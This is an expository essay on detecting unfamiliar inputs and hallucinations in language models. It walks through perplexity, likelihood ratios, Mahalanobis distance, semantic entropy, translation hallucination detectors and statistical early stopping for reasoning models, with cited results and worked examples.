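If a model gives every token in a row of random characters a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity is 1/0.0001, or 10,000. If it gives every "dog" in a long run a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Ordinary text might have a perplexity of 20. A filter that flags everything above 1,000 catches the random characters but misses the repeated word, because its perplexity is even lower than that of ordinary text.

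Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, measured this effect on sentences. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, and used its perplexity to detect altered pairs. The AUROC was 19.6 percent when the phrase "and true is true" was added five times, and 4.5 percent when the second sentence repeated most of the first but replaced a word with its opposite. Reversing the score would turn 4.5 percent into 95.5 percent, but the reversed detector would accept random characters.

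The most probable input can be a strange one. If a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. But that sequence has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of occurring, and nearly every actual set of 100 tosses includes some tails, usually around ten. Similarly, a model can give a high probability to one word repeated many times, even though ordinary text rarely looks like that. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed checking whether an input's probability is typical for the model, not just whether it is high. Their test detected unfamiliar data in several cases where probability alone had failed.

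For text, a simple version would flag unusually low perplexity as well as unusually high. That would catch the repeated word, and probably also "Lorem ipsum", software licences and famous poems, which a model may have almost memorised.

### What confidence and perplexity each miss

Some words in a text help to decide its label and others don't. In a film review, "beautifully" suggests a positive verdict, while "movie" occurs in good and bad reviews alike. Arora and colleagues call words like "beautifully" semantic features, s, and words like "movie" background features, b. If s and b are independent, the probability of a label y for a text x is

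p(y | x) ∝ p(b | y) · p(s | y) · p(y)

Background features are equally common under every label, so p(b | y) has no effect on the result. Changing "movie" to "book" should therefore hardly affect a classifier's confidence, though it can raise the perplexity of the text.

Arora and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa's confidence and GPT-2's perplexity, after fine-tuning both models on the familiar text. The table gives AUROC for some of their tests.

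| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics | 36 other news topics | 60.2% | 78.9% |
| Four kinds of encyclopedia entry | Ten other kinds | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Film reviews, SST-2 | Business reviews, Yelp | 98.7% | 57.5% |
| Film reviews, IMDB | Business reviews, Yelp | 77.9% | 67.1% |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI | Pairs from other genres, MNLI | 96.7% | 75.6% |
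| Sentence pairs, MNLI | The same with a misspelt word | 43.9% | 57.7% |

Perplexity did better in 11 of the 12 tests in which the subject or style changed. Confidence did better in both tests with new categories, although two tests are not much evidence. Neither method could reliably detect a single misspelt word.

A low AUROC for confidence can be acceptable if the model still performs well on the unfamiliar input. The RoBERTa model trained on IMDB film reviews classified 95.4 percent of the Yelp reviews correctly, almost exactly its accuracy on film reviews. Its confidence stayed high because it could still do the task, and rejecting those reviews would have been over-abstaining. But when a model trained on SNLI was tested on MNLI, accuracy fell from 90.1 to 77.9 percent, so a warning would have been useful.

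Plausible nonsense would probably get past a perplexity filter. The BullshitBench question about "fiduciary intensity" uses the vocabulary of ordinary legal writing, so its perplexity is unlikely to be unusually high.

### Comparing two models

Probability can mislead even without repetition. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained an image model called Glow on small photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured how predictable new images were to the model, using bits per dimension, where lower means more predictable. New photographs of the same kind averaged 3.46, but pictures of house numbers, a kind of image the model had not been trained on, averaged 2.39. Over the 3,072 numbers in an image, the unfamiliar pictures took about 3,300 fewer bits. Two other types of model had the same problem, including one that predicts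 an image pixel by pixel, much as a language model predicts text.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, traced a similar result to the background of the images. Their model, trained on pictures of clothing, gave higher probabilities to handwritten digits because digits contain more empty pixels, which are easy to predict. They therefore trained a second model on copies of the clothing pictures with some of the values replaced at random. This background model learned about empty pixels but much less about clothes. The detector subtracts one log-probability from the other:

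LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p_0(x)

Here p is the original model and p_0 is the background model. Both predict empty pixels about equally well, so those pixels cancel out. A low result marks an image as unfamiliar. The AUROC rose from 9 percent to over 99 percent.

A more realistic test used DNA fragments, with newly discovered bacteria as the unfamiliar class. The method raised the AUROC only from 62.6 to 75.5 percent. The newer bacteria were often close relatives of those in the training data, and the method worked better for more distantly related bacteria.

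For a specialised language model, a background model already exists. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compared a fine-tuned model with the general model that it came from:

S(x) = p_general(x) / p_tuned(x)

Suppose fine-tuning on legal documents raises the typical probability of a token in such documents from 0.05 to 0.1. For a legal text of 100 tokens, S is then 0.5 to the power of 100, which is almost zero. The legal training doesn't make a recipe more probable, so its S stays around 1 or rises, and the system flags it. A repeated word should also have an S of about 1, because it is equally predictable for both models. In principle, the ratio could catch the repetition that perplexity misses. But Zhang and colleagues designed it for meaningful language, and fine-tuning may change a model's probabilities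 for gibberish in unpredictable ways.

They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on posts from internet newsgroups and tested whether it could detect film reviews as unfamiliar input. With SST-2 reviews, the AUROC was 0.8 percent for plain probability and 100 percent for the ratio. That contrast exaggerates the ratio's benefit because SST-2 reviews are short, and the plain score multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so a short text scores higher than a long one almost regardless of its content. With the longer IMDB reviews, plain probability reached 75.5 percent and the ratio again reached 100 percent. An earlier method based on distances had also reached 99 percent or more on both sets, so the test was fairly easy.

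Short questions are harder to judge because they contain little evidence. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the specialised model answer first, then applied the ratio to the question and answer together. For example, when MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 trained on mathematics problems, was asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, it divided 30 states by 50, multiplied the result by 50 and answered 30. Such an answer is strong evidence that the question was outside the model's field. The ratio is less useful for a general chatbot, which has no narrow field to compare with the rest of language.

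### Distance from the training data

A summariser fine-tuned on BBC news sometimes summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tried to catch such cases using the model's internal vectors. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the training texts through the model and average the encoder's final vectors for each text into a single vector z.
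2. Calculate the mean μ of these vectors and their covariance Σ, which describes how much they vary in each direction.
3. For a new text, measure how far its vector is from the mean.

The measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training texts vary little. Suppose the vectors have two numbers and a mean of (0, 0), with a variance of 4 in the first number and 0.25 in the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 4/4 = 1 and 4/0.25 = 16.

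Some texts are far from the average of any collection, familiar or not. Ren and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the distance to the mean of a large, varied collection of web text, which gives a relative distance. They tested both distances on the summariser and on an English-to-French translation model. The table compares the AUROC of each distance with that of the output's perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own summary or translation.

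| Task | Unfamiliar text | Output perplexity | Distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 42.4% | 65.1% | 82.8% |
| Summaries | Chat dialogues | 85.1% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Translation | Subtitles | 35.9% | 90.0% | 96.9% |
| Translation | IT | 34.3% | 82.8% | 95.9% |
| Translation | Koran | 65.7% | 73.7% | 95.7% |
| Translation | Medical | 36.3% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
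| Translation | Law | 39.2% | 51.1% | 38.9% |

Output perplexity did worse than guessing on five of the seven kinds of text. The model assigned higher probability to its translations of IT manuals and film subtitles than to its translations of familiar text. Relative distance did much better on every kind except law, where it also did worse than guessing.

The failure on law is less serious than it looks, because the model translated law better than the other unfamiliar fields, and flagging the legal texts would have meant withholding good translations. Almost half of the distinct words in those texts also occurred in the training data, a larger share than for any other test set.

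A system that has to decide when to abstain therefore needs to predict the quality of its output, not just detect unfamiliar input. Ren and colleagues measured how well scores predict quality using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if a score ranks all outputs in the right order of quality and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to quality. Relative distance detected unfamiliar text better than perplexity did, but it was worse at predicting translation quality. For translations of familiar and unfamiliar text together, τ was 0.195 for relative distance and 0.286 for perplexity.

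The two scores fail on different translations, so Ren and colleagues combined them by ranking all outputs on each score, converting the ranks to percentiles and adding the percentiles. A translation at the 30th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance gets 120, so the system withholds it before one at the 60th and 40th, which gets 100. This raised τ to 0.361. Ignoring ties, the sum put about 68 percent of pairs of translations in the right order, compared with 64 percent for perplexity alone. The gain was small, but it put the sum slightly ahead of COMET (67 percent), a separate network trained on human judgments of translations.

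The gain was larger for summaries, with τ rising from 0.300 to 0.415 when people judged the quality. When the researchers used the combined score to withhold a growing share of the summaries, they removed those of dialogues and Reddit stories first. They removed almost no summaries of news articles until they were withholding about 30 percent of the total.

### Disagreement between sampled answers

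Methods that use internal vectors need access to the model's internals, but repeated sampling needs only its answers. Sampling assumes that a model without the relevant knowledge will give different answers each time.

Comparing the wording is not enough, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compare meanings in three steps:

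1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Ask another language model whether each answer implies the other, and group those that do.
3. Calculate the entropy over the groups c.

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x)

P(c | x) is the total probability of the answers in group c, or the group's share of the samples if the probabilities are not available. Ten different wordings of one answer form a single group, so their semantic entropy is 0, while an entropy calculated from the wordings would be log 10, or about 2.3. If six of ten answers say that the cancer drug sotorasib targets one mutation and four name another, the semantic entropy is −0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4, or about 0.67. The three different dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai's birthday would give log 3, or about 1.1, the highest value possible for three samples.

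Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy identified wrong answers, which is a different task from identifying unfamiliar input. Its average AUROC was 79.0 percent over five sets of questions and six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. This compares with 69.1 percent for entropy based on wording, 69.8 percent for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 68.7 percent for a classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different collection, while semantic entropy needs no training.

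Semantic entropy is 0 when a model gives the same answer ten times, whether that answer is right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not address consistent errors. These errors include common misconceptions in the training data, and probably also ChatGPT's consistent reading of " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". The problem may grow as models improve, since Chakrabarti found that larger Qwen3 models repeated their false claims more consistently. When asked a nonsense question about "fiduciary intensity", a model might invent a different scoring system each time, which the method would detect, or repeat the same one, which it would miss.

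The method can also raise false alarms by counting one answer as two. A model sometimes dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, and the grouping step treated these as different answers.

In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether these detectors still work in languages that a model knows less well, using four models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The models' accuracy fell sharply in the lower-resource languages. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County, Texas, in English and German, but invented other towns in Hindi and Bengali. The detectors' performance often fell several times less than the models' accuracy, and was sometimes better than in English. The models apparently retained some internal sign of uncertainty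 in languages where they could not recall the correct answer.

In this study, a small network using the model's internal state did better than semantic entropy, the reverse of Farquhar and colleagues' result. The comparison favored the network because Datta and colleagues trained and tested it on the same kind of question. For semantic entropy, they also grouped answers by vector similarity rather than by whether each implied the other. The network transferred poorly when trained only on English, so a developer would need labelled answers in each language, and these are hardest to get in the languages that most need them. Even Urdu and Bengali have far more text online than Dinka or Kanuri, so the results may not extend to languages that a model has barely learned.

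### Checking translations

Earlier tests of detectors for translation hallucinations mostly used damaged sentences or unfamiliar subjects, which make hallucinations common. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) searched for the rare hallucinations in translations of ordinary sentences. They translated about 1.3 million clean sentences from German into English, and professional translators labelled 3,415 translations that detectors had ranked among the most suspicious. Of these, 60 percent were correct, 31 percent contained lesser errors and only 9 percent, or 294, were hallucinations.

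The best detector that did not need a human translation was the average log-probability of the words in the output:

(1/L) Σ log p(y_k | y_<k, x)

This is another form of output perplexity, and it requires no extra computation because the model already calculates these probabilities. It detected about as many hallucinations as a version of COMET that compares the output with a human translation.

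More specialised methods did worse:

- Counting repeated phrases raised no false alarms but found only 32 of the 86 repetitive hallucinations.
- Looking for one translation shared by several source sentences flagged 47 translations, of which 10 were hallucinations.
- COMET-QE, which estimates quality without a human translation, detected ordinary errors well but missed almost all of the fully detached hallucinations. Requiring its agreement would have discarded nearly 80 percent of the hallucinations that log-probability found.
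- Heavy attention to the token that marks the end of the source, which researchers had often taken as a sign of hallucination, mostly picked out correct translations.

Xu and colleagues later confirmed the last result with their own measure. The end token accounted for 11.2 percent of the source's contribution in good translations and 10.8 percent in hallucinated ones.

Log-probability did well in the tests by Guerreiro and colleagues, but output perplexity was often worse than guessing in the translation tests by Ren and colleagues. One reason is that Ren and colleagues tested whether perplexity could identify unfamiliar source text, not bad translations. Another is that Guerreiro and colleagues used sentences like those in the training data, and Ren and colleagues found that perplexity becomes a poorer guide to quality as the input becomes less familiar. A developer could therefore rely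 on log-probability for ordinary news but not for a language or subject that the model barely knows. The way Guerreiro and colleagues selected sentences also makes every detector look better than it was, because the translators never saw hallucinations that no detector had ranked as suspicious.

A system that detects a bad translation can try again instead of abstaining. Guerreiro and colleagues generated ten alternatives for each of 200 flagged translations by randomly switching off parts of the network, then kept the alternative that COMET-QE rated highest. The share of correct translations rose from 33 to 85 percent, and the number of hallucinations fell to about a third. Most of these hallucinations were therefore chance failures on sentences that the model could translate. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair. If a sentence is in a language that the model never learned,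 there may be no good alternative, which leaves abstaining as the only remedy.

### Stopping a reasoning model early

Reasoning models often express uncertainty in their reasoning and then ignore it in their answers, so the reasoning gives a detector additional evidence. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, use these expressions to stop the model when a question is ill-posed, for example because it lacks a necessary number. They compared reasoning about school mathematics problems with reasoning about versions that had some information removed, and used the differences to list 102 expressions of uncertainty, including "impossible to determine". Their detector counts these expressions as the model writes, so it also works with commercial models whose internals are private.

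The counts need a threshold, since models express some doubt about good questions too. One of their two rules uses the density of the expressions, meaning their number divided by the number of tokens so far. A developer runs the model on n well-posed questions, checks the density every 250 tokens and records the highest value for each question. The threshold is the k-th smallest of these values, where

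k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and α is the acceptable rate of false stops. With 99 questions and α = 0.05, k is 95. If a new well-posed question comes from the same source, its highest density is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five, so the chance of a false stop is at most 5 percent. The developer does not need any examples of bad questions, which are difficult to collect because users can leave out so many different things.

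The other rule asks whether the expressions are arriving faster than usual. If N_t expressions have appeared after t tokens, and the gaps between them on good questions have a mean of μ tokens and a standard deviation of σ, the rule calculates

Z_t = (N_t − t/μ) / √(t σ²/μ³)

Suppose μ and σ are both 200. After 2,000 tokens, the model should have written about 10 expressions, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. If it has written 20, Z is about 3.2. More checks make a false alarm more likely, so the rule raises its threshold with the number of checks. For eight checks and a 5 percent limit on false alarms, the threshold is about 2.5, so the model stops. Xie and colleagues treat this rule as an approximation because it assumes that the gaps are independent.

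They tested both rules on 12 reasoning models, deliberately using different kinds of question from those used to set the threshold. Stopping early saved computation and made the models more reliable, especially in mathematics. However, the guarantee on false stops does not strictly hold when the questions differ in this way, and neither rule can help if a model accepts a nonsense question without expressing any doubt.

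A 5 percent rate of false stops would also be high for ordinary use, because most stops would be false if only 1 question in 100 were ill-posed. How much a false stop harms the user depends on what the system does next. Xie and colleagues suggest that it could summarise the model's doubts or ask for clarification, and either would be much less harmful to a user with a good question than "I don't know".
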